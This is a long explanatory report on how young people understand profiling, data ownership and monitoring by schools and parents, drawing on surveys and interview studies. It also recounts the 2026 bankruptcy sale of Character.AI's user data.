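MediaSmarts, a Canadian media literacy organisation, ran focus groups in which 13- to 17-year-olds played a prototype of an educational game and discussed it after each of three phases. MediaSmarts' *Algorithmic Awareness* reports that many of them did not know about proxy data, which is information that stands in for a trait nobody has recorded, or realise that a company could use it to infer race, sexual orientation or health. Andrew, 15, said he hadn't known how much a platform could connect using machine learning.

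The evidence from young Europeans is harder to interpret. *We and AI*, a 2021 survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on digital society, found that most respondents believed companies did not know their political beliefs (57 per cent), religion (68 per cent) or sexual orientation (51 per cent) from their digital communication. The institute took this as a sign that data collection practices are not common knowledge among young people.

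That may well be right, but the percentages alone can't establish it, because nobody checked what the companies held about the respondents. Some respondents may have been right that no company had worked out their religion. Facebook's old advertising label "Quran" suggests that companies have drawn this kind of conclusion, but it doesn't show that they had drawn it about any particular respondent. A better question would have been whether a company *could* work out someone's religion from what they watch and click, because that question has a right answer.

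Companies now infer age as well, and surveys have trouble measuring how much young people know about it. By January 2026, 51 per cent of British 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles said a service had asked them to prove their age, up from 41 per cent before new child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Ofcom adds that some services instead estimate age in the background from a user's activity, so children have little awareness of the check. Surveys that rely on children's reports can therefore record face scans but miss these estimates.

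### Knowing that data moves between companies

Most of the children Wang and colleagues interviewed thought their data stayed on the platform where they had left it. One compared data to footprints, which you leave only in places you have been. Some suspected platforms shared data, but only five of the 48 could explain how this might happen.

Twenty-two children thought that sharing or tracking worked through Google, which is partly right because Google owns YouTube. But one child concluded that YouTube could not track someone who used a different search engine. Google also supplies advertising and measurement tools to many other companies' websites, so switching search engines stops only one of the ways it can collect data.

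When the researchers asked how YouTube made its guesses, none of the children suggested that it might use data from other websites, even though the second video had just described this. Perhaps they took it as part of Lola's story rather than as a fact about YouTube. When asked directly, one child didn't really think it was possible, then decided it might be and said they had never thought about it. Children probably need more than a short explanation to retain this idea.

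The young Europeans surveyed in 2021 were more alert to data sharing. About 70 per cent were worried to some extent about misuse of their data and about companies passing it to one another. But people can worry about this without knowing how it happens. Since 68 per cent believed that companies did not know their religion, at least roughly 38 per cent must have held that belief while also being worried.

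There are no recent figures comparable to the five in 48. In 2024, Revealing Reality reported from the first round of its study for the ICO that children struggled to imagine how companies might use their data. Its report on the second round, *How data shapes children’s digital lives*, notes that algorithms tailor feeds to children's behaviour, while children are often left unaware of how platforms use their data. Young people also now have more to understand, because OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers, and what a 19-year-old buys in a shop may inform the adverts in her chatbot.

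### Knowing how long data lasts

Researchers know least about what young people think happens to their data over time. Neither Ofcom's question about algorithms nor the ySKILLS statement covers this. The closest evidence from the YouTube interviews is that 19 of the 48 children thought uninstalling their apps would delete the data they had left online.

Uninstalling an app removes it from the phone, but the company's records are on its own servers, usually attached to an account, and can go back years, as the adolescents in Kondo and colleagues' study found. The children's mistake is understandable if they think their viewing history is stored inside the app, because deleting the app would then delete the history.

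A child who knows that a company has her viewing history may still not think about what the company has inferred from it. Deleting basketball videos from that history, for example, does not necessarily reset the score the app calculated from them. None of these studies asked young people about this.

### Why the feed teaches some things better than others

Young people learn that feeds respond to them by watching it happen. In Ofcom's *Children’s Media Lives* (2025), based on fieldwork with 21 children in late 2024, recommendations seemed to react quickly to what the children viewed and interacted with. When Amira, one of the children, liked a Korean drama, more of them appeared.

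Young people get little direct feedback on what companies infer about them, share or store. If an app concludes that a viewer is about 13, it normally doesn't tell her, and any change in her feed looks like more of what she already watches. A transfer of data between companies may lead to an advert, as it did for the Czech teenager who saw computers everywhere after visiting an online shop, but the advert doesn't show how the information got there. When a company stores a record for three years, nothing on the screen shows it.

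Children may also draw a wrong conclusion from what they can see. The YouTube interviewees tended to judge whether the service collected a type of data by whether it needed that data. They could see why YouTube would want their viewing history, but many doubted that it collected their location, age or gender, because they couldn't see how these would help it find videos. That is a sensible inference from what appears on their screens, but it leaves out advertisers, who can use a viewer's age and location.

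Only seven of the 48 mentioned that platforms could make money from data, and they mainly thought that better recommendations would attract more viewers and so more advertising. They had not worked out that advertisers might pay more to reach a particular kind of child.

Young people seem to know more about why companies profile them than about how. One of the Canadian participants, a 16-year-old, said that everything "boils down to advertising", and Shiv knew that OpenAI wanted him "hooked". *I love it, but I hate it*, by Hollis and Jupp Kina, reports on peer research with 49 people aged 14 to 24 in four parts of the UK, many of them people whom ordinary research tends to miss. Participants said their use was shaped by algorithmic nudges and design choices that put profit ahead of their wellbeing, and they felt a general anxiety about constant surveillance. In the latest *Children's Media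 Lives* interviews, some children described social media as mainly commercial rather than social, for the first time in the study's twelve years.

Spending more time online does not seem to be enough to fill the gaps in children's knowledge. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier project with more than 200 children aged 8 to 12, which found that repeated exposure to data collection did not in itself teach them about it. In Wang and colleagues' own interviews, children who had talked about data with their parents or at school tended to explain it better, while age made no strong difference.

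Ofcom's figures, by contrast, rise steeply with age. The two findings are compatible, partly because Ofcom asked about noticing and surveyed young people up to age 17. The interview study's 48 children were also too few to reveal a moderate difference between age groups. Their families had volunteered, mostly after seeing school newsletters, and lived around London and a university city. Wang and colleagues suspected that they knew more than average, so a typical British child of that age in 2021 probably understood less than the study's counts suggest.

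### Fine for entertainment, less so for anything else

Many young people who know about profiling do not object to it. Among the British 8- to 17-year-olds who knew about algorithms in 2024, 44 per cent were happy for apps to use information about them to decide what to show them, and 35 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Agreement was lower among teenagers (about 40 per cent) than among 8- to 12-year-olds (about half). In the 2021 European survey, 74 per cent were comfortable with or indifferent to an algorithm recommending news to them.

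The Canadian teenagers judged data use by its purpose. MediaSmarts found that most had few reservations about companies using personal information to recommend entertainment. But they strongly disliked data brokering, in which companies trade personal information, and called it "scummy" and "unethical". They also objected to platforms lumping their information into categories to train algorithms without their knowledge or consent. When they learnt how companies could infer traits such as race and health, their reactions ranged from "kinda weird" to "evil".

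The British children reacted in much the same way to two invented cases. In one, YouTube advertised things at different prices to different children. In the other, it showed Barbie dolls and make-up to girls, and science books and robots to boys. One child's response, "Don't make assumptions about me!", became the study's title.

These reactions are sincere, but the Canadian participants had just played a game designed to raise awareness, and the British children were responding to examples chosen to look unfair. So it is hard to tell from either study whether young people object to inference in general or only to unfair uses of it.

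In the British interviews, many of the same children could not connect their own experience of YouTube with what they had just criticised. One hadn't noticed any stereotyped content. Another didn't care what YouTube learnt, because it would not "influence me in any way". A third was much warier and thought profiling had already affected their family outside the app. The child's parents had been refurnishing their house, had perhaps searched for something online, and then started getting calls from agencies asking whether they wanted to rent it out.

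It is morally reasonable to accept profiling for some purposes and not others, but that position is hard to act on. A system might use the same likes that bring Amira more Korean dramas to guess her age or sex. She cannot keep the recommendations and prevent the guesses just by choosing what to watch. Someone would have to limit what the company may do with data it already has.

### What one survey answer can show

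A teenager who knows nothing about profiling can still reject the ySKILLS statement that everyone gets the same information when they search. She may be thinking that people type different words or live in different countries, or she may have learnt that statements beginning with "everyone" are usually false. Someone who does know about profiling might accept the statement because she is thinking of basic facts, which come up the same for most people. So the figure of about 45 per cent that remains after allowing for guesswork is still rough.

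Asking more questions would help a good deal. Someone guessing has a one in two chance of getting one true-or-false statement right. With five statements, one for each of the things described above, the chance of getting them all right is one in 32. The pattern of errors would be even more useful, because a teacher could see that a class understood feeds but thought that uninstalling an app deleted its records. The statement about uninstalling would be easy to write and has a clear right answer.

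Knowing a general fact is also different from applying it. In 2024, Ofcom showed 8- to 17-year-olds who used search engines a Google results page for trainers and asked why the top four results came first. Only 33 per cent correctly answered that the only reason was that companies had paid, down from about 40 per cent in each of the two previous years, even as awareness of algorithms rose. Paid placement is not profiling, but both help explain why people see particular content.

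Teenagers' confidence is also a poor guide to what they know. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of teenagers felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those confident teenagers failed to pick out an AI-generated image, which is about 13 per cent of all teenagers. But a single image, like a single statement, is a weak test, and some of those who passed will have guessed.

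Interviews avoid much of this because the researcher can ask why. Wang and colleagues would not have learnt that one child had the right idea about Google but the wrong idea about search engines if the child had not kept talking. The researchers also gave the children a lot of information during the interviews, so it is hard to say what the children already knew. A survey could borrow part of the method by showing each respondent a recommended video, asking why it appeared, and asking what else the company could work out about a person who watched it to the end.

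## Who young people think owns their data

A 15-year-old who calls her ChatGPT conversations "my data" may mean that she made them, since she typed the words, that they are about her, since they describe her nerves before a match, or that she should decide what happens to them. *Data ownership* is the belief, or the legal claim, that data about a person belongs to that person, but people use the phrase for all three meanings. Often, not all three apply to the same data. If she photographs a friend, she made the picture but it is about him. Her school report is about her, though her teachers wrote it. An app's guess that she is 13 is also about her, but she neither made it nor has any say in it.

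Young people's answers about who owns their data can seem contradictory across studies, in large part because researchers have asked about different kinds of data and used "own" in different senses.

### Facts that a child hands over

In *Data ownership judgments in childhood*, Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori (2026) told 218 children aged 5 to 12 about Sally, a girl who gives information to a computer game. Some of it was personal, such as the street she lives on, and some was general knowledge, such as that houses have kitchens. The researchers asked 90 children whether each piece of information now belonged to Sally, the game or no one. They asked the other 128 who should be "in charge" of it, which they explained as choosing who gets to use it and who hears about it.

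The general facts served as a control, because a child who names Sally for everything may simply be picking the girl in the story. A child who names her more often for her address than for the kitchens has noticed that the address is about her. When asked whom the information belonged to, children older than about seven and a half made this distinction, but younger children did not clearly do so. The question about who should be in charge produced a similar pattern. Among 10- to 12-year-olds, the odds of naming Sally were about three and a half times as high for personal information as for general information. They were about twice as high among 8- and 9-year-olds and almost the same for both kinds of information among 5- to 7-year-olds.

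Nancekivell and colleagues conclude that by about age 8 children can think of data as property and therefore understand their data rights online. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. In their experiment, Sally deliberately gave a game personal information, and many of the older children still thought the game owned it. The experiment also didn't cover data collected or inferred without the user deliberately providing it. A child who thinks Sally owns her address may have no opinion about who owns a record of how long she played or the game's guess at her age.

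### Steps and viewing histories

Children can also feel that they own data traces. In *Whose data are they?*, Agesilaou and Kyza (2022) had 63 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils, roughly 10 to 12 years old, use activity trackers during a series of lessons. They interviewed the pupils before and after the lessons and held group discussions during them.

The analysis used the idea of psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" whether or not it legally is. This feeling is supposed to grow when people control a thing, know it well or put something of themselves into it. A pupil may well feel that her step count is hers, since she walked the steps and can check the number on her wrist.

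The pupils treated the tracker data as theirs and overlooked other parties with a share in it. Agesilaou and Kyza connect this to the pupils' limited awareness of how data travels and how companies make money from it. A strong sense of ownership therefore doesn't show that a child understands what happens to her data. She may feel that the step count is entirely hers because she doesn't realise that a company has it too. The pupils were also willing to concede ownership in some cases, and had criteria for deciding when.

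In Wang and colleagues' interviews with 7- to 13-year-olds, 32 of the 48 children thought that YouTube owned, or had rights to, the records of what they watched, searched for and subscribed to. One reasoned that YouTube provides the videos, so the records are "like their thing". But almost all the children firmly believed that their location, age and gender were their own personal data.

One possible reason children regarded their step data as their own, but not their YouTube viewing data, is that the steps so obviously come from them. YouTube supplies the videos, the app and the list of what a child has watched, so the child's own part, choosing and watching, may seem small. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies involved different children and different questions, and the tracker lessons encouraged pupils to think about their data.

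One of the YouTube interviewees explained it differently, saying that personal data is "something that is not already on their platform". By that rule, a record stops being personal once a company has collected it, so a company could gain the right to any data by taking it. The rule also fails to protect what the children wanted to keep. YouTube can infer age from viewing, so a child who withholds her age but shares her viewing history may give away both.

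Another child said "I kind of technically own them", but thought YouTube had the right to know and control the records because the children were on its platform. This child separated owning data from deciding what happens to it, but the figure of 32 combines children who thought YouTube owned the records with children who thought it only had rights to them.

Later in the interviews, 46 of the 48 children said they wanted to be able to stop platforms from using their data in ways they didn't know about. That includes at least 30 of the 32 who had said the platform owned their data or had rights to it. Asking children who owns their data is therefore a poor way to find out whether they care about controlling it.

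### Deciding what happens to data

Researchers have mostly asked older teenagers about control over their data, even in studies that also use the word "ownership". For *Privacy Ethics Alignment in AI*, Barthwal, Campbell and Shrestha (2025) surveyed 16- to 19-year-olds, parents, educators and AI professionals, and used the results to build PEA-AI, a framework that treats privacy as a continuing negotiation between these groups. They define one of its five themes, "data ownership and control", as how much control young people have over their personal data and how far they take part in discussions about privacy. The definition leaves out whom the data belongs to.

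Barthwal and colleagues analysed answers from 151 young people. On average, they rated the importance of control over their data at 4.09 out of 5, the control they felt they had at 3.35, and their comfort with sharing data at 2.83. The team suggests that the 3.35 rating reflects a gap in *privacy self-efficacy*, a person's confidence that they can manage their own privacy. But 3.35 is above the midpoint of the scale. The difference between how important people rated control and how much they felt they had was also larger among parents and educators (4.46 against 3.40) than among young people.

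Even that comparison is shaky, because the groups may not have answered the same question. The published item that seems to correspond to perceived control is about how often a person considers users' control over data in their work, a question that makes sense for a software developer but not for a 16-year-old.

On average, young people rated control as more important than the benefits of data use (3.87) and were less comfortable with sharing data than either group of adults. These averages don't fit well with the team's claim that young people often put convenience ahead of control. No young people took part in the interviews or focus groups, so the framework's account of their side of the negotiation rests on survey ratings and written comments. One respondent worried that an AI would guess everything about people and that "sensitive topics I research could be recorded forever". This worry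 is about what the records reveal, so legally owning them would not remove it.

A January 2025 paper by the same researchers, *Investigation of the Privacy Concerns in AI Systems for Young Digital Citizens* (Campbell, Barthwal and colleagues, 2025), reports results only from parents, educators and AI professionals, despite its title. The researchers received only 13 responses from 16- to 19-year-olds and excluded them as too few to analyse. Their finding that education and awareness influence attitudes to data ownership and control therefore describes adults. The group's earlier review, *Navigating AI to Unpack Youth Privacy Concerns* (Shrestha, Barthwal and colleagues, 2024), found that young people felt a lack of control over their information, but the 108 papers it covered included opinion pieces as well as studies of users.

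Feeling powerless was also common in Europe. In the Weizenbaum Institute's 2021 survey, 42 per cent of young people described users as rather powerless over data ownership and what happens to their data. A respondent could agree with this and still believe that her data is rightfully hers. The other 58 per cent did not necessarily think users had power, since some may have chosen a middle answer.

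People who feel powerless don't always demand more protection. Gagrčin, Toth and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived personal and societal data harms shape users' data control preferences*, found that young Europeans who saw data practices as harmful to themselves tended to give up on individual control. Those who saw harm to democracy were more likely to support both personal and regulatory protections.

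Young people can be much more precise about control when they discuss a particular service. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, ran online workshops with 32 young people about Mia, a chatbot for Australian youth mental health services. The researchers had designed it for professionals and wanted to adapt it for patients. The 19 participants who filled in a follow-up survey were aged 18 to 30, and 14 of them had experienced mental health problems that affected their everyday lives.

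Participants wanted to know what the chatbot would collect, who would have access, how long the service would keep the data, and whether it would use the data to retrain the model. They also wanted their raw conversations to stay private, so that they could speak freely, and to decide whether to share them and with whom. But they accepted that clinicians should see the AI's conclusions from those conversations, such as a summary of the person's needs or a warning that someone was at risk. They expected to see these conclusions too. One participant would have been "a bit annoyed" to learn that a clinician had a view of them that they couldn't read.

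The participants' compromise gives users the strongest control over data they provide and a weaker claim, mainly to see it, over data inferred about them. This is a thoughtful answer to a hard problem, but a summary isn't necessarily less private than the conversation behind it. A reader learns more, and faster, from "possible eating disorder" than from two hundred lines of chat about calories. Participants probably found the arrangement acceptable because the readers would be clinicians, who have duties of care and confidentiality. That doesn't suggest they would let a general chatbot company pass such summaries to anyone else. Poulsen and colleagues report themes rather than counts, so it is unclear how many of the 32 participants agreed.

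### What the law gives people instead

In most legal systems, nobody owns personal data the way a person owns a bicycle. The owner of a bicycle can stop others from riding it, sell it, and usually get it back from someone who bought it from a thief. Facts don't fit this pattern well, because many people can have the same fact at once. In the late 1970s, an English court decided that a Liverpool University student who had got hold of an exam paper before the exam had not stolen the information in it, because confidential information was not property under the law of theft.

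A teenager who writes a story with a chatbot normally owns the copyright in the sentences she wrote. Chatbot companies' terms commonly let her keep it but give the company broad permission to use her text. Copyright protects her wording but not facts about her, such as that she is anxious or was online at two in the morning.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and in a British version in the UK, gives people rights over data about them, whoever made it. They can ask a company for a copy and, in some circumstances, have the company delete the data. People cannot sell these rights or sign them away, and the rights still apply when a new company takes over the data. The GDPR's preamble refers to people having control of "their own personal data", but nothing in the regulation makes them the legal owners of that data. The law calls the company a "controller"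 because it decides why and how to use the data, which is also different from owning it.

By this standard, the children who thought their viewing history wasn't personal were wrong, at least where YouTube can link it to them. Wang and colleagues count the children's beliefs about ownership among their gaps in knowledge. That is a little harsh on those who thought YouTube had some right to the records, because a company can lawfully hold personal data under certain conditions. They would be wrong, though, to think this lets the company do whatever it likes with the data.

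The United States has no general federal privacy law. A federal law covers data that online services collect from children under 13, and a growing number of states give their residents broader rights. Otherwise, much depends on what a company has promised in its privacy policy. People generally don't own data about themselves, but there are a few exceptions. Alaska, for instance, makes the results of a DNA test the property of the person tested.

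### Would a property right help?

Some people want the law to treat all personal data more like Alaska treats DNA results. Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, argued in 1999 that a property right would make companies negotiate before they took data, whereas weaker protections let them take it first and argue about the harm later. *Student data?*, an opinion article from Student Privacy Compass, calls for students to own the data that schools and their suppliers hold, with parents and schools acting as stewards. Children also already have the idea of ownership, and the 8-year-olds in Nancekivell's study could apply it to Sally's address without needing to know what a controller was.

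A property right could matter a great deal when a company goes bankrupt. The creditors of a bankrupt dry cleaner can have its machines sold, but not the coats customers left, because the business never owned them. If users owned their chats in the same way, a bankrupt chatbot company would have to give them back.

The main objection to data ownership is that owners can sell their data. A company could put the sale into its sign-up terms, and a 16-year-old who wants help with her homework tonight would probably accept them. Pamela Samuelson, another American legal scholar, pointed out in 2000 that buyers of ordinary property can usually resell it to anyone, while people who care about privacy often care most about who gets the data next. A teenager who had sold her data would have less control than a European teenager whose rights still apply after every transfer.

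A teenager's age would complicate the sale of her data. In most American states, people under 18 can back out of most contracts, which might protect her. But parents or guardians usually manage valuable property for a child, so if she owned her data, they might make the decisions about it. Many teenagers would dislike that. Barthwal's young respondents gave an average rating of 2.52 out of 5 on parents' rights over young people's data, compared with 3.39 among parents and educators.

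It is also often unclear who would own the data. Umar wrote the messages when he complained to ChatGPT about arguments with his friends, but they were partly about his friends. If data belongs to whoever made it, an app owns its guess that a viewer is 13. The viewer owns that guess if data belongs to the person it describes, but then Umar's friends also own part of his chat and could perhaps forbid him from describing the arguments to anyone.

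Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by banning resale or letting people cancel a sale at any time, but each restriction makes the right less like ownership and more like data protection. Nancekivell and colleagues raise the possibility that some children see personal data as inalienable, meaning that nobody can transfer it, like a part of the body. A child who thinks this may say "it's mine", but her view is closer to the GDPR's approach than to ordinary ownership.

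Young people in these studies mostly ask to know and decide who uses their data rather than to be paid for it, so data protection seems, on balance, to suit them better. The argument from bankruptcy is still serious, though, particularly in countries where the other protections are weak.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI is an American service where people chat and role-play with invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes young people using the characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners. Earlier in 2026 the company settled lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide.

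Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (anoni.net, 2026). It used Chapter 11, which lets a company deal with its debts and sell assets under a court's supervision. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The assets for sale included its users' accounts and conversations.

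American bankruptcy law has a special rule for selling customers' personal information, and it depends on what the company promised. If the company's privacy policy forbids passing the information to outsiders, a sale that breaks the promise can go ahead only after the court has brought in an independent adviser, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, and approved the sale. If the policy allows the transfer, no ombudsman is needed, though the judge still has to approve the sale as a whole. Congress added the rule in 2005, a few years after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer records it had promised never to share, including children's names and birthdays. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the records destroyed.

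Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court for an ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms. Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C. also wanted one. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not order the appointment.

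So the company's case rested on a document it had written itself. To understand what she was agreeing to, a 14-year-old would have had to find the part about transfers and imagine the company failing. Most of Wang and colleagues' interviewees assumed that data stays on one platform, and a child with that assumption would probably not have considered what would happen to her data if the company failed.

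The states also set nine conditions on how user data is handled. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported in early November that the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of them. The court could still impose such terms when it approved the sale.

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data, with an offer of $10 million. The company tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge accepted the bid on condition that they be named. They turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. If the backers had stayed secret, users could not have found out who was about to get their conversations.

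By then 42 state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, were trying to stop the sale. They said Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that children and families who used the service "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder". The attorneys general argued that any buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises, and that the court should protect sensitive conversations, especially those of minors, from unrestricted transfer or resale. They wanted these limits to apply to whoever held the data, much as GDPR rights do, but did not ask for users to own it.

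Harrison Dupré later reported that, besides the chats, the data for sale included users' IP addresses, locations and risk scores. The risk scores were presumably inferred, so users did not write them and probably never saw them.

The bids also give a rough idea of how much money a property right might be worth. The opening offer of $10 million comes to about 48 cents for each American account. A teenager who owned her chats and sold them would have received less than that, because the bidder was also buying the app and the brand.

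The auction took place as planned, and on 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International puts the cash part at $24.7 million, which raises the cash per American account to about $1.18. Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property with a separate $20 million bid, but the licence does not cover the app or the chat histories. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform if the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through.

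The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the service running, and that adults' data would move with it so they could still reach their accounts, characters and old chats. It also announced that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any associated data. This was a big concession on the point the states had pressed hardest. As of 5 December the sale was not final. The court was due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month.

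How much the exclusion protects young people depends on details the company did not announce. A 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth year may count as an adult, unless the company has worked out her real age. Somebody who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 may also count as an adult, so the conversations they had as a child could go to the buyer. The company also did not say what will happen to the minors' data excluded from the sale, including whether anyone will delete it. The sale includes the company's AI models too, so if Character.AI trained them on teenagers' conversations, the new owner will get whatever the models learnt.

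The exclusion may also disadvantage the teenagers it protects. Some of them spent months inventing characters and writing stories with them, and they may lose this work unless the company lets them take a copy. A teenager who sees her chats mainly as something she made might want them moved to the new owner, while one who sees them as a record of the worst year of her life might want them deleted. Either could reasonably call the chats "my data", but the sale terms do not take her preference into account.

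## How young people see monitoring by schools and parents

Most of Character.AI's users had presumably never heard of the firm that bid for their conversations, but young people do know the parents who can track their phones' location and the teachers who record how they behave. Companies supply the tools for this monitoring, so records of a detention or a bus journey can also end up on a company's servers.

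### What the tools record

British schools keep much of their information about pupils in apps that parents can open at any time. Revealing Reality's *CDL Year 3 Report*, on the latest home interviews for *Children's Data Lives*, describes several of these apps. Edulink showed Farah, 11, her attendance, timetable, achievement points and behaviour points, and her mother kept track of her through many of the same platforms. The school of Mason, 15, used ClassCharts, in which teachers give pupils positive or negative points. Mason had 356 and needed 600 to go to the prom. He had heard that pupils would soon be able to spend the points on things like queue-jump passes, and called them "in-game currency but for school". The father of Madiha, 13, could see her detentions and what she had eaten at school.

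Family tracking apps such as Life360 and Find My Friends show a person's live location to anyone they share it with. Life360 can also show where someone has been and how fast they were travelling in a car.

Many American schools also watch what students do on their computers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties, regularly surveys students about this. Its definition of student activity monitoring covers logins, searches, emails and the contents of students' screens, which staff can sometimes watch live.

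Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell software to find warning signs of suicide or violence. It typically scans what students write or search for on school accounts and sends an alert when something resembles the examples or phrases it looks for. Someone at the company or school may then check the alert. Some schools also use data to make predictions about individual students. In the 2024–25 school year, 20 per cent of American teachers said their school or district analysed student data to predict which students were more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence, according to *Hand in Hand*, CDT's latest survey (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025).

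Because serious danger is rare, most alerts can be false even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five students in a school of 1,000 are in serious danger in a given month. Software that catches four of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other students will raise about 24 alerts, about 20 of them for students who are not in serious danger. Some of those 20 may have been flagged for an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. A school could reasonably accept 20 awkward conversations in order to reach the other four students, but that depends on whether a counsellor or a police officer has those conversations.

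### Trusting whatever the school chose

Most of the British children were positive about technology at school, which they found fun and efficient. Few could recall anyone consulting them about it. Amy, 11, received a Chromebook with her school email already on it, so she "didn't actually have to do anything". Revealing Reality found that children and parents tended to assume that platforms chosen by a school were appropriate and served children's best interests.

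They knew little about who received the data. Farah thought only her parents, her teachers and, if she wanted, the rest of her family could see her Edulink record. Amy realised that the company behind Sparx, a homework platform, might see her work, but guessed it would use the work to tell schools when pupils were doing exceptionally well. Erin, 16, found a setting in Google Classroom that limited the data she shared, such as her web activity and search history. She was puzzled that anyone would need it, because she used the service only for schoolwork.

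The companies' own practices give some reason to doubt this trust. ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) covers audits of 28 companies whose products are widely used in UK schools. Many described themselves as only following schools' instructions but also used children's information for their own purposes, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*. A company that does this becomes a "controller" under data protection law, with legal duties of its own.

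5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children's data in education technology*, a response from a children's rights charity, lists product development among those purposes. It says the auditors found some contracts that let companies keep children's information to train AI, and that nearly all the companies had incomplete records of what they did with data. But the ICO also found encouraging practices in information security, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* reports that the companies accepted 98 per cent of the ICO's 596 recommendations.

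These findings describe a sector, so they do not show that anyone has misused Farah's record. But they suggest that asking a teacher would not always have helped her, because some schools did not know either. The children trusted their school because they reasonably assumed it had checked.

For *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data* (2026), Deeney, Sonig and colleagues interviewed 20 American adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 caregivers in 2023 about tools that track things like voice, facial expression, movement, location and heart rate to help clinicians assess mental health. Most of the adolescents and caregivers considered these data highly sensitive and were reluctant to share them beyond the clinical team. Many trusted existing privacy protections, but they often misunderstood them or overestimated their reach. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, binds healthcare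 providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, but it often doesn't cover heart-rate readings in a consumer app.

The participants had already taken part in research using such sensors and watched a seven-minute explanatory video before the interview, so people without that experience probably know less. The study also shows that someone can take the sensitivity of their data seriously and still be wrong about who may use it.

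### What American students think of monitoring

American students generally know that their schools monitor them. In Laird and colleagues' survey, 87 per cent of students in the last four years of school said theirs did and 7 per cent were unsure, while only half of parents said their child's school did. The surveys were nationally representative and included 1,030 students, according to CDT.

School monitoring can also continue at home. Among teachers at schools that monitor, 29 per cent said that monitoring covered students' personal devices and 39 per cent said that it continued outside school hours. This can happen, for example, when a student signs in to her school account on the family laptop and the school's software starts running there.

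Students' comfort with monitoring fell for two years and then rose again. CDT's *Out of Step* (2025) reports that 49 per cent of 1,316 students surveyed in summer 2024 were comfortable with it, down from 52 per cent in 2023 and 63 per cent in 2022. Another 31 per cent were uncomfortable, and most of the rest were neutral. Among LGBTQ+ students, 35 per cent were comfortable, compared with 55 per cent of other students. In Laird and colleagues' survey, which covers the following school year, at least 57 per cent of students overall were comfortable.

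LGBTQ+ students have a particular reason to be wary of monitoring. At schools that use it, 18 per cent of them said it had led to someone outing them or another student (revealing their sexuality or gender identity without consent), compared with 12 per cent of all students. Among all students at these schools, 45 per cent said that they or another student had got into trouble for something online, and 20 per cent said that the police had contacted them or another student.

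These percentages measure the share of students who know that any of this has happened to them or to someone else at their school, not a student's own chance of it happening. If everyone in a school of 1,000 hears that the police visited one boy, all 1,000 can truthfully answer yes. Whether students feel watched may depend more on knowing about such cases than on their own chance of being affected.

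The share of students worried about the privacy and security of the data their school collects fell from 62 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2024, even though comfort with monitoring also fell. In the latest survey, comfort had risen, but the share worried about their data was almost unchanged, at 49 per cent. The questions differ, so the comparison is tentative, but disliking being watched and worrying about the records seem to be partly separate.

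### Location sharing and parental controls

Many of the children in the first round of *Children's Data Lives*, in 2024, shared their live location with parents, friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. Revealing Reality found that they saw knowing someone's location as a sign of closeness or care.

For some families, tracking was also the condition for going out. One father, quoted in Revealing Reality's account of the three rounds, said his child needed a phone with a tracker, "charged and location on, or you can't go out". The child trades some privacy from the parents for an afternoon at the park. Other families never discussed tracking, and most of the parents did not think of it as a decision. Many also saw no reason to stop. One mother said friends of hers still tracked their children at 20 and 25.

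Sean was negative about location sharing in the second round. By the third, he was 17, working full time and sharing his location with his girlfriend on Life360. He could choose who saw his location and was old enough to stop sharing it, whereas a 12-year-old who turns the tracker off may not be allowed out.

Parental monitoring in general is very common in the UK. Turner's *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds* reports on an ICO survey, published in August 2026, of more than 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. It found that 91 per cent of parents used parental controls or monitoring tools. Forty-one per cent of children said they had tried to get round them, and 49 per cent of those found it easy. If the 41 per cent covers all the children surveyed, about one child in five has found controls easy to get round.

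The children who got around parental controls may have had reasons other than privacy. These controls include time limits and app blocks as well as tools that let parents see what a child is doing. Leesha, 10, opened a new Roblox account whenever her mother put controls on the old one, apparently because she wanted to play more Roblox. A survey would need to ask about restrictions and monitoring separately to find out how many children object to being watched.

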